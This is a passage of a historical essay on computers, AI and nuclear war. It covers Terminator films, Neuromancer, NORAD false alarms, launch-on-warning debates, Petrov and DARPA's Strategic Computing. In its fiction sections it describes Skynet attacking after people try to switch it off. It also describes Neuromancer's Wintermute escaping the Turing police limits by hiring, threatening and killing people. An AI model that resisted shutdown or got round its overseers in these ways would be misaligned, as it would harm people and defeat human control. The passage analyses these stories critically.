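The generals' decision to hand over control is more believable here than in the first film. The earlier machines flew planes without crashing, so Skynet looks like a safe choice for a larger job. Skynet can also begin its war without an army of robots, because two countries already have enough missiles aimed at each other and it only has to start the exchange.

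Self-awareness leads to Skynet's attack by frightening the people in charge, not by making Skynet cruel. They try to switch it off, and it attacks only after that. The film never explains why a self-aware computer should want to survive. HAL, in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, had a mission to protect, but no one mentions a mission for Skynet at this point, so the audience has to suppose that it wants to live in the way an animal does. That makes the sequel's version a rebellion, probably motivated by fear.

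The friendly Terminator fits a different explanation, in which the danger comes from the orders a machine follows. It is the same model as the killer in the first film, and it protects John because somebody changed its orders. When John forbids it to kill anyone, it shoots a guard in the legs and assures John that the man will live. The scene is comic, but it resembles *With Folded Hands* on a smaller scale, because the machine obeys the order exactly and John is still horrified.

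The heroes then try to prevent the war by finding Miles Dyson, the engineer whose work will lead to Skynet, and destroying his laboratory and the chips he has been studying. Brians welcomed the change from the first film's fatalism but thought the method foolish. He argued that killing or converting one brilliant scientist does not make an invention disappear, as the Americans learned when the Soviet Union built its own atomic bomb. He conceded that Terminators, unlike bombs, did not exist yet and might still be prevented.

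Reviewers of Terminator 2 in 1991 argued mainly about whether it was exciting. Stanley Kauffmann of The New Republic was bored for most of its 136 minutes, while Janet Maslin of The New York Times thought it a great improvement on the first film. James Cameron, who directed both films, said when the sequel was new that he had wanted to make people think about nuclear war and had "sugar-coated" the subject with an action thriller. Gale Anne Hurd, who produced the first film and wrote it with him, emphasized AI when she spoke in 2024. Bangor University quotes her as saying that the two of them knew AI and robotics were coming and wanted people to consider the consequences. Both accounts may well be true, but interviewers were far more likely to ask about AI in 2024 than when Cameron spoke.

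### The Turing police in Neuromancer

William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* came out in July 1984, a few months before *The Terminator*. Its AIs are at least as capable as Skynet, but there is no war. The law lets companies own AIs that do not grow beyond a set limit, and an international police force named after the computer pioneer Alan Turing enforces the limit. One character says that every AI has "an electromagnetic shotgun wired to its forehead." The police will destroy any AI that begins to work out how to make itself smarter.

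In the plot, an AI called Wintermute gets past this limit. It belongs to a rich family, and a member of that family gave it a need to join with a second AI, Neuromancer. It cannot remove its own restraints, so it hires people to do it. One of them is Case, a ruined computer hacker. His employers repair his damaged nerves in return for his help, but they also put sacs of poison in his blood that will dissolve if he doesn't finish the job. When three officers of the Turing police arrest Case, Wintermute kills them with machinery at the resort where he is staying.

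In Neuromancer, a police officer compares what Case is doing to a pact with demons. She worries about what a larger intelligence might do, whether or not it hates anyone. Wintermute doesn't hate people, but it kills those who get in its way, and it uses money, threats and false identities to get past a barrier it couldn't break by force. The police had planned for an AI that would try to improve itself, but they had much less defence against one that could pay people to improve it.

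The two AIs merge, and nothing terrible follows. The new mind tells Case that it has found another of its own kind in a distant star system, and it has no further interest in him. Gibson gives no reason for this good outcome. The machine had killed people who got in the way of its goal, and at the end of the book nobody happens to be in its way.

### What the plots needed

An audience has to be able to see the enemy, and Skynet never appears in the first film, so the viewer sees the Terminator instead, first as a large man and then as a metal skeleton with red eyes. Reese explains that the machines made it look human so it could get into the survivors' hiding places. That makes sense in the story, but it also means the viewer spends nearly two hours watching a body that can be punched, burned and finally crushed in a factory press, and hardly any time on the decision that caused the war.

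The war also has to last long enough for a resistance army to build up and for its leader, who was a boy when the bombs fell, to grow up. By the sequel's dates, Skynet fights for more than 30 years against people who live in tunnels, even though it has factories and aircraft and has already killed three billion people in a single day. The films include no explanation of how it kept its factories and power stations running after a nuclear exchange, or why it did not kill the survivors while they were starving.

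The story must also give people a chance of winning. In *The Terminator*, they have already won by 2029, and Skynet sends the Terminator into the past as a last resort. Reese says the resistance smashed Skynet's defences but says almost nothing about how. He credits John Connor's leadership, which gives the audience a hero but does not explain how guerrillas with rifles beat an opponent that could plan a world war in a microsecond.

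*WarGames* also has to explain why nobody disconnects the machine. The blog post in Computational Complexity suggests disconnecting the computers in the silos, then admits that this "wouldn't have kept the movie going". The writers anticipated the objection by having McKittrick's assistant say that there are more than a thousand missiles and no time to disarm them. Box Office Bounties 1983's *WarGames* (2014) reproduces her estimate that the computer will have the code in 5.3 minutes, which is just enough time for David to teach it noughts and crosses.

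## Why did computer scientists fear a nuclear war started by computer error?

On 3 June 1980, three years before *WarGames* depicted a similar false alarm, displays in American command posts falsely showed a Soviet attack. At 1:26 a.m., screens at the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching, and 18 seconds later they showed more. The staff telephoned NORAD, which supplied the warning data, but officers there had no sign of any launch. The screens in Nebraska cleared, then showed intercontinental missiles coming from the Soviet Union. Shortly afterwards, a display at the Pentagon showed submarine-launched missiles too.

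The controller in Nebraska ordered about 100 bomber crews to start the engines of their B-52s so that the aircraft could get away before any warheads arrived. Missile crews went to a higher state of alert. In Hawaii, a flying command post took off, ready to pass orders to warships. The senior duty officers at the three centres conferred. They doubted the attack because NORAD itself had detected nothing, the centres were receiving different information, and the numbers on the screens followed no logical pattern. They cancelled the alert 3 minutes and 12 seconds after it began.

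### A chip, a tape and the moon

NORAD's staff left the equipment as it was, hoping the fault would come back. It did three days later, and the bomber crews went out to their aircraft again. As Borning explains, engineers traced both alarms to a single failed chip in a computer that passed NORAD's results to the other command posts. This computer constantly sent filler messages to show its lines were working. A filler message had the same form as an attack report, except that the number of missiles detected was always zero. When the chip failed, random digits replaced the zeros.

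The messages carried no error check, although suitable methods were well known. The simplest method adds one binary digit to each message so that the number of ones is always even. If a fault changes a single digit, the number becomes odd and the receiving computer can detect the error. Borning thought it "a grave oversight" to send reports of nuclear attack without any such check, and he was willing to blame the alarm on the design as much as on the chip.

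An earlier alarm, on 9 November 1979, began when somebody fed a test tape of simulated attack data into a NORAD computer that was mistakenly connected to the live warning system. Because the tape imitated an attack, its data was harder to dismiss than a string of random digits. Ten fighters took off from bases in the United States and Canada during the six minutes before staff resolved the alarm. Science for the People reports that air traffic control centres across the country also received notice to prepare to clear the skies, and that missile bases went on low-level alert, in which crews take their launch keys out of strongboxes and put them in the slots.

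The rising moon caused a false alarm in October 1960 because of a gap in the specification. Better chips and better-trained staff would not have prevented it, so it worried Borning in a way that the two later alarms did not.

Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated the 1980 alarms for the Senate Armed Services Committee, and their unclassified report was Borning's main source. By then NORAD had made or begun several repairs. It was building a separate test site so that nobody could again mistake an exercise for an attack. It gave its officers a display of the information they were sending to the other centres, which would have exposed the June fault at once. It also added a *cyclic redundancy check* to its messages, a number that the sending computer calculates from the contents and the receiving computer recalculates to detect errors. Hart and Goldwater still expected more false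 alerts, because no check catches every error, and they said the country would have to rely on the people on duty to recognise those alerts as false.

### Why Borning thought war had not been close

*Science for the People*, a magazine that opposed the Pentagon's missile plans, said that the recent errors had come "dangerously close" to setting off a chain of events leading to nuclear war. But Borning and most people who had reviewed the incidents thought the United States was "nowhere near" launching its missiles in 1979 or 1980. The procedures gave duty officers enough time to notice that a computer was misbehaving, and required them to compare satellites and radars that were very unlikely to give false alarms at the same moment. Borning's judgement is more believable because he was arguing against trusting these machines, so a narrower escape would have helped his case.

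The duty officers also had plenty of practice, having held 3,703 routine conferences about possible missile launches between January 1979 and June 1980, or nearly seven a day. That figure comes from a passage of the Hart and Goldwater report that a lawyer read out at a court hearing on launch on warning, transcribed in the Ninth Circuit's *Johnson vs. Weinberger* (1985). In every case, the sensors had picked up a real physical event or somebody had changed the sensors' settings. Before 1979, more serious Threat Assessment Conferences, like the one on 3 June, took place once every few years. There were four in the nine months up to June 1980, according to *Science for the People*.

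Borning's reassurance applied to peacetime. Officers who expect an attack are less willing to blame a warning on a faulty computer, and he thought they would make poorer decisions under that pressure. Even on 3 June, according to Hart and Goldwater, there was "an air of confusion" after the controller had worked out that the data were false. Borning supposed that the confusion would have been much worse if anybody had suspected the attack was real. He concluded that a fault, a misjudged design or a human mistake during an international crisis was a greater danger than one isolated fault, which was probably not a main cause for worry.

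### What nobody could specify or test

Engineers already knew how to make computers more reliable. They could use better components, test programs more carefully, and have several computers vote on each answer so that the system kept running when a part failed. Borning thought that NORAD, which still used machines designed in the 1960s, could improve a great deal by adopting these methods. But he did not think they could ever make the system trustworthy enough, partly because each method brings new faults.

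A precaution against computer failure can make a new kind of failure possible, as it did on the first space shuttle. The shuttle carried four main computers running the same program and a fifth running a different one, so that no single failure could endanger the crew. Programmers had corrected an earlier timing fault, and their correction created a 1 in 67 chance that the computers would be out of step when switched on. That happened, and NASA had to delay the launch. A single computer could not have failed in this way. Borning cites an estimate that between 20 and 50 per cent of corrections to a program introduce a new error.

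A program can also do exactly what its programmer wrote and still give the wrong answer. In 1979 the authorities shut down five nuclear reactors after finding such an error in a program that predicted how well they would survive an earthquake. The program should have added the absolute values of a set of numbers, but it added the numbers themselves. Stresses of plus 5 and minus 5 would count as zero instead of 10, so a badly strained pipe could look safe.

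Some computer scientists hoped to prevent errors with a *proof of correctness*, in which a person or a computer proves mathematically that a program meets its specification in every case. In the 1980s this worked only for fairly small programs, and Borning thought the programs that analysed satellite warnings were far too large. His deeper objection was that a proof shows only that one formal description, the program, matches another, the specification. He suggested calling it a "proof of relative consistency". If the specification is wrong, a program that meets it will be wrong too. Even a perfect proof would not have prevented the 1960 false alarm, because the specification did not mention the moon. No formal method can establish whether a specification describes what people actually want, because that depends on the world and on their wishes.

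Experience can reveal what a specification has left out. The moon rises every day, so a working radar soon exposed that mistake. Borning argued that people can trust a complex system only after long testing under real conditions, because designers test for the problems they have already thought of. But NORAD's system had to work during a severe crisis, with American and Soviet forces on high alert, and perhaps during a nuclear war. Nobody could responsibly create a series of crises to test it. As far as the public knew, the two countries' systems had never been on high alert at the same time.

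Martin Moore, a software analyst, thought this argument went too far. In a message printed in the electronic newsletter *Forum on Risks to the Public in Computer Systems* (Neumann, 1985), he described his work on the system that destroys stray rockets at Cape Canaveral. Testing it fully would mean blowing up a rocket on purpose. Yet thousands of people might die if it failed to destroy a rocket heading for a town, and destroying a space shuttle by mistake would kill the crew. Moore believed that careful engineering had made the risk acceptably low. He also expected that somebody would eventually give a computer life-and-death authority over the whole planet, perhaps in a launch-on-warning system or the missile defence then under debate. He thought that if the best engineers refused to work on such a system, worse ones would do the work.

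Moore was right that people rely on many systems they have not fully tested, but his example, a range-safety system, was much simpler than NORAD's system. It deals with a rocket whose planned path is known in advance, and no opponent is changing his equipment or reacting to what the system does. Moore's second point is harder to answer, because experts' warning that a system cannot be made safe does not stop a government from ordering it.

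### Two forces that reacted to each other

A single failed chip had led bomber crews thousands of kilometres apart to start their engines, and the Soviet Union may well have seen some of the preparations. Soviet commanders could have raised their own alert, the Americans could have seen that and gone further, and each side would then have had real evidence that the other was getting ready. Pentagon officials said they had detected no change in Soviet readiness on 3 June. But an assistant secretary of defence said he was "going to duck that question" when reporters asked him about the danger of such a spiral.

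Borning argued that American and Soviet weapons and warning systems had become, in effect, a single system. In quiet times, it had enough people and delays to absorb one mistake, or perhaps several. In a crisis, the two halves became more *tightly coupled*, meaning that a change in one would produce a faster and larger change in the other. He compared this to the summer of 1914, when the European powers mobilised in answer to each other's mobilisations after the assassination at Sarajevo. Neither country could test the combined system, because each controlled only half of it.

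He also described a night in November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Soviet suppression of the Hungarian uprising, when the American command in Europe received four reports: unidentified jets were flying over Turkey, a hundred Soviet fighters were over Syria, a British bomber had been shot down there, and a Russian fleet was moving through the Dardanelles. General Andrew Goodpaster reportedly feared that this might trigger NATO's war plan, which then called for one massive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union.

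The jets turned out to be a flock of swans. The fighters were escorting the Syrian president, the bomber had come down with mechanical trouble, and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise. No computer was to blame. Four harmless events looked like a plan because they happened on the same night, when people were already expecting trouble. Borning worried that computers would make such mistakes harder to catch. Armed forces were collecting more information than staff could compare by hand, so contractors were developing programs to merge it into a single picture. An officer who saw only that picture would be less likely to notice that one of the reports behind it had a harmless explanation.

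### The case for launch on warning

Any policy that gave officers less time to question what their screens showed would therefore remove the protection that had worked in 1979 and 1980. But supporters of launch on warning were trying to solve a serious problem. The silos were vulnerable, and official doctrine required land-based missiles, submarines and bombers each to be able to retaliate on their own.

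The United States had two other ways to protect its land-based missiles. It could try to shoot down the attacking warheads, but this was difficult and expensive, and a treaty restricted it. Or it could keep moving a new missile, the MX, between many shelters so that the Soviets would not know where to aim. This would take a great deal of money and land, and the Soviets might build enough warheads to hit every shelter. Launch on warning would protect the missiles with better sensors and communications. An enemy who expected to hit empty silos would also have less reason to attack.

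The physicist Richard Garwin also made a moral argument for launch on warning. According to Science for the People, which opposed him, he argued that there would be no reason to aim missiles meant for launch on warning at Soviet silos, since those would already be empty. The missiles would then be useless for a surprise attack on Soviet missiles, so the Soviet Union would have less reason to fear one. Garwin admitted that some chance of error would remain, but he thought the policy was enough of an improvement to justify the risk.

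His plan had safeguards. The country would fire about 50 missiles, not its whole force, and their warheads would stay unarmed unless they received a coded command in flight. If the warning proved false, the government could withhold the command and lose only the missiles it had fired.

In 1983 the Reagan administration stopped looking for a new way to base the MX missile and proposed putting it in existing silos. Senators asked whether it would be vulnerable there. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and General John Vessey, whom Reagan would ask about *WarGames* a few weeks later, replied that it would be vulnerable only "if we ride out the attack". When the senators pressed them, neither would say whether the country was moving towards launching under attack.

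Many opponents of launch on warning were not pacifists. William Perry, a former head of Pentagon research and an enthusiast for military electronics, said he could not discuss the policy "without breaking into tears", because it amounted to handing over the decision to start a world war. Herbert Scoville, a former deputy director of the CIA, said, "I don't think the fate of the world should depend on computers." A 1979 RAND study objected that the Soviets would in effect decide when America fired its missiles. *The Economist* called the idea madness and argued for building the MX missile instead.

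*Science for the People* doubted that the problem was real. A Soviet attack that destroyed every American silo would leave the submarines and bombers, about two-thirds of the nuclear force, and no Soviet leader could expect to survive their retaliation. It also saw a difficulty with giving the president a final veto. Launch on warning could work only if the president approved it without stopping to think, but a sensible president who saw a screen full of incoming missiles might refuse to do anything irreversible until a warhead had exploded, which would be too late.

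Borning concentrated on false alarms. He noted that a government would almost certainly activate launch on warning only during a crisis, which would mean admitting that it did not trust its sensors and then relying on them when caution mattered most. Garwin's unarmed missiles did not reassure him, because Soviet radar operators would see 50 missiles coming and could not know that the warheads were unarmed. The Soviet government might launch in reply to an attack that the Americans still intended to call off.

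Borning thought the pressure to launch early came from keeping important weapons and command posts in fixed places that an enemy could hit. Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, had proposed a policy under which nobody could order a nuclear reply for 24 hours after an attack. Submarines could easily wait that long, but it was less certain that enough of the government and its communications would survive to give them an order.

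### A tiny chance of the wrong accident

Garwin had calculated the risk of an accidental launch. His missiles would fire only on receiving a secret 20-digit code, so he asked how often lightning or electrical noise might produce it by chance. He expected fewer than one stray signal a year that could register as a code. Even assuming 1,000 a minute, he found that the risk would shorten the average human life by less than a tenth of a second.

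The arithmetic is sound. At 1,000 a minute, a missile would receive about 526 million random signals a year. There are 10²⁰ possible 20-digit codes, so the chance that any of the signals is the right one is

526,000,000 ÷ 10²⁰ ≈ 0.000000000005,

or about five in a trillion each year. Borning accepted that the figure was correct in a narrow sense but called it "most misleading", because it covered one kind of accident and ignored the rest.

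When accidents are rare, the total risk is roughly the sum of the risks of each separate kind. Suppose that there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that a false warning arrives during a crisis and the president believes it. This figure is invented, and nobody knows the true one. The total risk is then

0.0001 + 0.000000000005 = 0.000100000005.

Almost all of the risk of a nuclear war started by computer error comes from false warnings. A longer launch code would not reduce this risk, because the code only proves that the order came from someone entitled to give it, and a president deceived by a faulty sensor would still send the correct code.

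Very small probabilities were also suspect because engineers often calculate them by multiplying the probabilities of separate failures, which works only if the failures are independent. Suppose a satellite and a radar each give a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If the causes are unrelated, both will do so on the same day about once in a million days. But if a single cause sets off both once in 10,000 days, the true risk is about 100 times greater. In 1975, a fire in one tray of cables at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama disabled many safety systems that engineers had meant to back each other up. Borning took this as a reason to distrust tiny probabilities in general. Garwin's plan also gave up some of the protection that independent sensors provide, since it would have relied on infrared satellites alone to trigger a launch, without waiting for radar.

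### Clifford Johnson goes to court

On 29 February 1984, Clifford Johnson, a computer manager at Stanford University, sued Defense Secretary Weinberger, seeking a ruling that launch on warning in peacetime was unconstitutional. The arrival of American cruise missiles in his home town, London, had prompted the suit. He had the backing of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group that campaigned against military reliance on computers and had also helped Borning with his research.

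Johnson's complaint, which Neumann printed in the newsletter, defined launch on warning as any procedure for firing nuclear missiles in response to an electronic warning before anybody had confirmed that fighting had begun. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and makes the president commander of the armed forces. Johnson argued that launch on warning left neither of them time to exercise judgement, so a machine could commit the country to war without their decision. He also argued that it created a substantial chance of war through computer error and broke the United Nations Charter, which requires countries to settle disputes peacefully.

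A district judge dismissed the case that July as a political question, one the Constitution leaves to Congress and the president. Johnson appealed, and three judges heard his lawyer, Claudia Brisson, in San Francisco a year later. They asked her whether Congress could make launch on warning lawful by approving it. Brisson said approval would resolve only the first objection, because the president would still be delegating his command to a computer, which Congress could not authorise.

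John Penrose, for the government, did not defend launch on warning. He told the judges that the question was whether a court should decide the matter at all, not whether the policy was "the dumbest idea since the Dred Scott decision", the Supreme Court's notorious 1857 ruling in favour of slaveholders. Presidents could already order limited military action without a declaration of war. When a judge asked whether firing a nuclear missile would count as limited, Penrose said it would be limited in time, and the judge replied that it would be "very limited in time for everyone".

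According to the Ninth Circuit transcript, one judge restated the case by saying that if a computer could start a war without any human decision, then the real decision to go to war was the decision to install it, which the president had made without Congress. Penrose replied that Congress had approved any such system by paying for it. The judge was not persuaded that funding amounted to approval.

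A judge also raised a harder problem for Johnson, suggesting that if foreign bombers had crossed the American coast in 1940, the president could surely have sent up fighters, and even attacked the bombers' airfield, without first summoning Congress. Penrose agreed, and added that a submarine off Washington might soon be able to hit the city in 90 seconds, yet on Johnson's theory the government could not even prepare to respond. The judge's comparison leaves out Johnson's main worry, a false alarm, because the bombers in it were real. The judge acknowledged this, saying that a machine's mistake might lead the country to start a war while believing it was defending itself.

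In November 1985 the appeals court upheld the dismissal on different grounds. As the Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1985) reported, the judges found no evidence that the government had officially adopted launch on warning, and federal courts may not give advice on a policy that might not exist. Such evidence was hard to produce because the launch procedures were secret and Brisson had told the court that Johnson did not intend to call military witnesses about their orders. The court did not decide whether a president may delegate a launch to a computer. Johnson apparently tried again, since Borning described a case of his against the secretary of defence as still in progress in 1987.

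### What the Soviet Union kept secret

Borning had very little evidence about Soviet warning computers. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner more than two hours after the airliner entered Soviet airspace, which suggested to him that the Soviet command system had problems. A paper on accidental nuclear war by a senior Soviet scientist discussed the American alarms but mentioned no Soviet ones, and the Pentagon would not say what it knew.

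A serious false alarm had occurred on 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after the airliner came down. Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel, was on duty at a satellite control centre near Moscow when the computers reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. He told his superiors it was a false alarm, though he could not be sure. He thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, he did not fully trust the new satellites, and the ground radars showed nothing. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds. The designers had not allowed for this, just as the designers of an earlier warning system had not allowed for the moon in 1960. The false report came from infrared satellites, the only sensors Garwin's plan would have used.

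It is hard to judge whether Petrov prevented a nuclear war, as people often say, because he did not control any missiles and his superiors might also have waited for radar confirmation. But he did what Borning said people were there to do, at a time when US-Soviet relations were much worse than in 1980. Neither the Western nor the Soviet public knew about the alarm at the time. Petrov's former commander, General Yuri Votintsev, described it in memoirs in the 1990s, and the *Washington Post* published an interview with Petrov in February 1999.

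The other secret was Perimeter, a system that went into service in 1985 to retaliate if an attack killed the Soviet leadership. By later accounts, leaders would switch it on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and it lost contact with the high command, the authority to launch would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could fire rockets that would fly across the country, broadcasting launch orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet planners had considered and rejected a version without the officers.

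Borning had guessed at such a system in a footnote. He wrote that in a crisis a country might set its forces to "fail-deadly", so that they would launch if they heard nothing from headquarters for some time, and that any such plans would be highly classified. The missile silos in *WarGames* work this way. Perimeter was less automatic, and it may even have reduced the danger from a false alarm. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on it, later argued that a leader who was sure of retaliation after his own death had less reason to fire on an uncertain warning. But Perimeter depended on people in a bunker making a sound decision after losing touch with everyone who could advise them.

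The Soviet government never announced Perimeter, so the system lost much of its value as a deterrent. Strangelove complains about the same mistake in Kubrick's film. Blair described Perimeter in the *New York Times* in October 1993, nearly two years after the Soviet Union dissolved.

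## What was the dispute over artificial intelligence in weapons and missile defence?

In 1983 the American government began two programmes that would have given computers a larger part in fighting wars. President Reagan began the first on 23 March by asking scientists for a way to stop nuclear missiles in flight. He then ordered an intensive study of the technology, according to the Department of Defense's *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (1984), and this led to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or Star Wars. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) began the second, Strategic Computing. The American military had paid for most AI research since the late 1950s, according to *Computing, research, and war*, an article in Communications of the ACM, but it did not tie the money to particular products until the 1980s.

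A missile shield would have to act within minutes, and DARPA hoped to build machines that could act sensibly on their own. Critics in computer science objected to both plans for much the same reason. They did not think anyone could make a program behave reliably in situations its designers had not foreseen.

### A radar that lost four aircraft

DARPA knew about this weakness and used it to justify the programme. Its October 1983 plan, *Strategic Computing*, describes a computer-controlled radar from a recent war. The radar was supposed to follow aircraft through any manoeuvre, but the enemy owned the same model and had found a way to beat it. Enemy pilots approached in groups of four and split in four directions as they came over the horizon. The radar kept pointing at the middle of the group, jittered, and lost all four aircraft.

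The fix was simple, but the soldiers in the field had no way to put it into the machine. Programmers at home had to recreate the situation, write and test new software, and fly it out to the radars. Even working urgently, they needed several days.

DARPA concluded that computers with fixed logic were of limited use in war and that the military needed machines that could adapt. It put much of its hope in expert systems because engineers could change their rules quickly without rewriting the rest of the program. This would have shortened the delay in correcting a fault, but someone would still have had to see the radar fail, work out why, and write a better rule. A missile shield would have only one battle, so a rule written after a failure would come too late.

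DARPA used missile defence as its example of the hardest case. Such a system would have to react so fast that "almost complete reliance will have to be placed on automated systems", and the factors affecting its decisions would be complex and unpredictable. DARPA also reported that commanders worried about what autonomous systems would do as peace turned into war, when the rules about whom to shoot at might change quickly.

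### Three machines for three services

DARPA expected to spend about $600 million on Strategic Computing in the first five years. It chose three military projects that were difficult enough to force the research forward. According to *Computer technology* in Issues in Science and Technology, the projects also helped to win allies, with a robotic vehicle for the Army, a "pilot's associate" for the Air Force, and battle-management software for the Navy.

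DARPA's planned vehicle would find its own way across 50 kilometres of country at up to 60 kilometres an hour, look for targets and report what it found. By comparison, Stanford's robot cart covered 3 to 5 metres an hour. DARPA estimated that the vehicle would need 6,500 rules, compared with 2,000 in the average expert system, and would have to apply them about 100 times faster. Its vision system would need to run at least 10 billion instructions a second, about 250 times as many as the most powerful conventional computers could, on equipment weighing no more than 500 pounds. The first use would be reconnaissance, though DARPA also listed "weapons delivery" among the possible missions.

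The pilot's associate would talk with a fighter pilot, watch the aircraft's systems for early signs of trouble and take over routine chores. Each one would learn its pilot's preferences. If a wing was damaged in combat, for example, it might adjust the controls to the sensitivity its pilot liked. DARPA made clear that the associate would help the pilot, not replace him.

The battle-management system was intended for the commander of an aircraft-carrier group. It would infer what the enemy intended, propose several responses, simulate the likely result of each and explain its reasoning. The commander would choose a response, and the system would then write and send the orders. After each phase of the battle, it would revise its own rules based on what had happened. DARPA expected the system to need about 20,000 rules.

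The Pentagon's outside advisers thought these were the right projects but disagreed about how soon they might work. In the Defense Science Board's *Military Applications of New-Generation Computing Technologies* (1984), members of a task force under the geneticist Joshua Lederberg put their conflicting forecasts in separate signed appendices. Some feared that optimism about AI would distort what the military bought over the next ten years. They also noted that a laboratory demonstration might use 100 rules and take a day to answer, while a system on which lives depended might need 10,000 rules and have to answer in one second. Collecting the rules could cost more than everything else combined, because someone first had to understand the human skill the machine was meant to copy.

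General Electric's part of the programme built on an earlier program that diagnosed faults in locomotives. GE researchers had spent two years putting the knowledge of one retiring expert into it. *Pentagon Program Is at Cutting Edge of Artificial Intelligence*, published in the Los Angeles Times, describes a researcher guiding an imaginary destroyer past radar on Lake George in New York State. The team's hardest task at that point was to make the new program change its conclusions as information came in. An enemy fleet would also try to mislead the program, a problem that did not arise in diagnosing locomotives.

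### The objection from unforeseen situations

The organised opposition began in 1981 as a mailing list at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, California, where people could work on computing without pressure to seek DARPA funding. One of its founders, Severo Ornstein, had worked on SAGE, a computer network for American air defence. The group named itself Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) in 1982. Finn and DuPont's history of its first decade, *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (2020), found that the group copied Physicians for Social Responsibility, whose doctors opposed nuclear war as experts on its medical effects.

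CPSR's members disagreed about what kind of experts they should be. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman asked whether they should object to military computing because it was wrong or because it would not work. Brian Cantwell Smith, the first president, wanted to concentrate on what computers could not do, and the group mostly followed him. This let people with different politics belong to the group and gave the press a reason to listen. It also made CPSR's public case depend heavily on the machines being unreliable.

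Ornstein, Smith and Suchman set out that case against Strategic Computing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1984. They argued that AI programs, like other computer programs, "may act inappropriately in unanticipated situations". They regarded this as a fundamental limit that better engineering would not remove, and concluded that nobody should use such systems for decisions with potentially devastating consequences.

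The CPSR critics could have used DARPA's radar example just as well. Both sides accepted that ordinary programs fail when something unexpected happens. DARPA thought AI would solve this problem, while the CPSR critics thought AI had it too. MYCIN, a medical program that recommended antibiotics for a patient about to die of cholera, supports the critics, at least for the expert systems of the time. A supporter of AI could have answered that people also make mistakes when surprised, as officers did when they mistook swans for jets. But the duty officers of June 1980 noticed that the numbers on their screens made no sense, although nobody had told them to look for that fault.

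Jon Jacky, another opponent, writes in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons* that his June 1985 article in The Atlantic was probably the first in a popular magazine to explain that software would be a serious problem for SDI. In a book chapter two years later, he accused fellow computer scientists of making excuses for DARPA, which had long paid for general research without asking for weapons but was now asking for them. Many in the profession supported Strategic Computing, including some at the Xerox centre where CPSR had started. They saw a chance to fund the field for a generation.

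### What a correct program leaves out

Smith developed the technical objection furthest in *The Limits of Correctness*, a paper he gave in 1985. Borning had pointed out that a proof compares a program only with its specification. Smith argued that anyone writing a specification must first have a model, a simplified picture of the part of the world that the computer will deal with.

One of his examples was a program that plans milk deliveries for a dairy. The specification might require one delivery to each shop and the shortest possible driving distance, and the program works out the route. A mathematician can prove that the route meets the specification, but both are based on a model of shops, roads and distances. If a bridge is closed and the model doesn't include the closure, the van may be unable to follow the route even though the proof is valid.

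Every model leaves things out, since a complete one would be as complicated as the world. Smith argued that a computer nevertheless acts on the world, for example by sending a van down a road or firing a missile. Logicians have a well-developed theory of how programs relate to models, but he knew of none about how models relate to the world, so the word "correct" implied much more than a proof could establish. By this account, the trouble with the 1960 radar began before anyone wrote its program, with a model of the sky that included missiles but not the moon.

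Smith argued against treating a proof as a guarantee. People also rely on simplified pictures, so he did not show that computers are worse than people in this respect. He left open how much evidence of other kinds, such as years of ordinary use, would be enough, though a missile shield could never have years of ordinary use.

### Decisions that people should keep

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had raised a different objection in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He argued that there are things computers ought not to do even if someone finds a way to make them do it. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a short program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's typed remarks into questions. It understood nothing, and he was appalled that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists hoped to treat patients with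 programs of this kind.

Joseph Weizenbaum distinguished deciding from choosing. A computer can decide which of several options best serves a stated aim, because that is calculation. Choosing the aim, or setting one aim aside for another, takes judgement, which he thought people acquire by living a human life among other people. A machine would never have lived such a life, so he thought it wrong to give it any task that calls for wisdom.

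John McCarthy of Stanford wrote an openly hostile review of the book. He had once asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and he still held that there was nothing we could not eventually tell it. He also saw no reason to forbid a program on principle if it did people good.

Weizenbaum's argument does not depend on the state of the technology. Ornstein and his co-authors feared incompetent machines, as did Jacky, so a machine that handled surprises better than any officer would have weakened their case but not Weizenbaum's. Hardly anyone in the dispute over Strategic Computing worried about a computer like Skynet, which is frightening because it is so capable. The drawback of Weizenbaum's position is that he had to say which decisions need wisdom, and people who already rely on a machine for one of those decisions may disagree.

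### Senators ask about the president

Some politicians thought launching a missile defence was such a decision. The best time to hit a long-range missile is in the first three to five minutes of flight, while its engine is burning brightly and before it releases its warheads and decoys. Finding the president and explaining the situation would take up most of that time.

In April 1984 officials including George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, and Robert Cooper, the director of DARPA, acknowledged to a subcommittee of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that a computer might have to start the missile defence by itself. Senator Paul Tsongas asked whether anybody had told the president that he was no longer part of the decision, and Keyworth said that he had not. Senator Joseph Biden asked what would happen if the president made a mistake and the Soviet Union took it for an attack. Cooper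 suggested that technology might make it impossible for the president to make a mistake. Biden replied that he was now convinced he did not want Cooper running the programme.

The computer discussed in the exchange would have fired defensive weapons, and no witness proposed letting it launch a nuclear attack. Some of SDI's own advisers argued the following year that the worst such a system could do by mistake was destroy a satellite or a harmless rocket, since its lasers would not penetrate the atmosphere. They made an exception for the physicist Edward Teller's scheme to power the weapons with nuclear explosions in space. Their argument is less reassuring than it sounds, because a government that lost its satellites without warning during a crisis would suspect that missiles were coming next, and American and Soviet forces already reacted to each other in the way that worried Borning.

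Cooper's answer also shows how far apart the two sides were. Biden treated the president as a safeguard against the machine, while Cooper was thinking of using the machine to guard against the president. Even McKittrick, a character in the previous year's film *WarGames*, had wanted to replace only the missile crews.

### Parnas resigns

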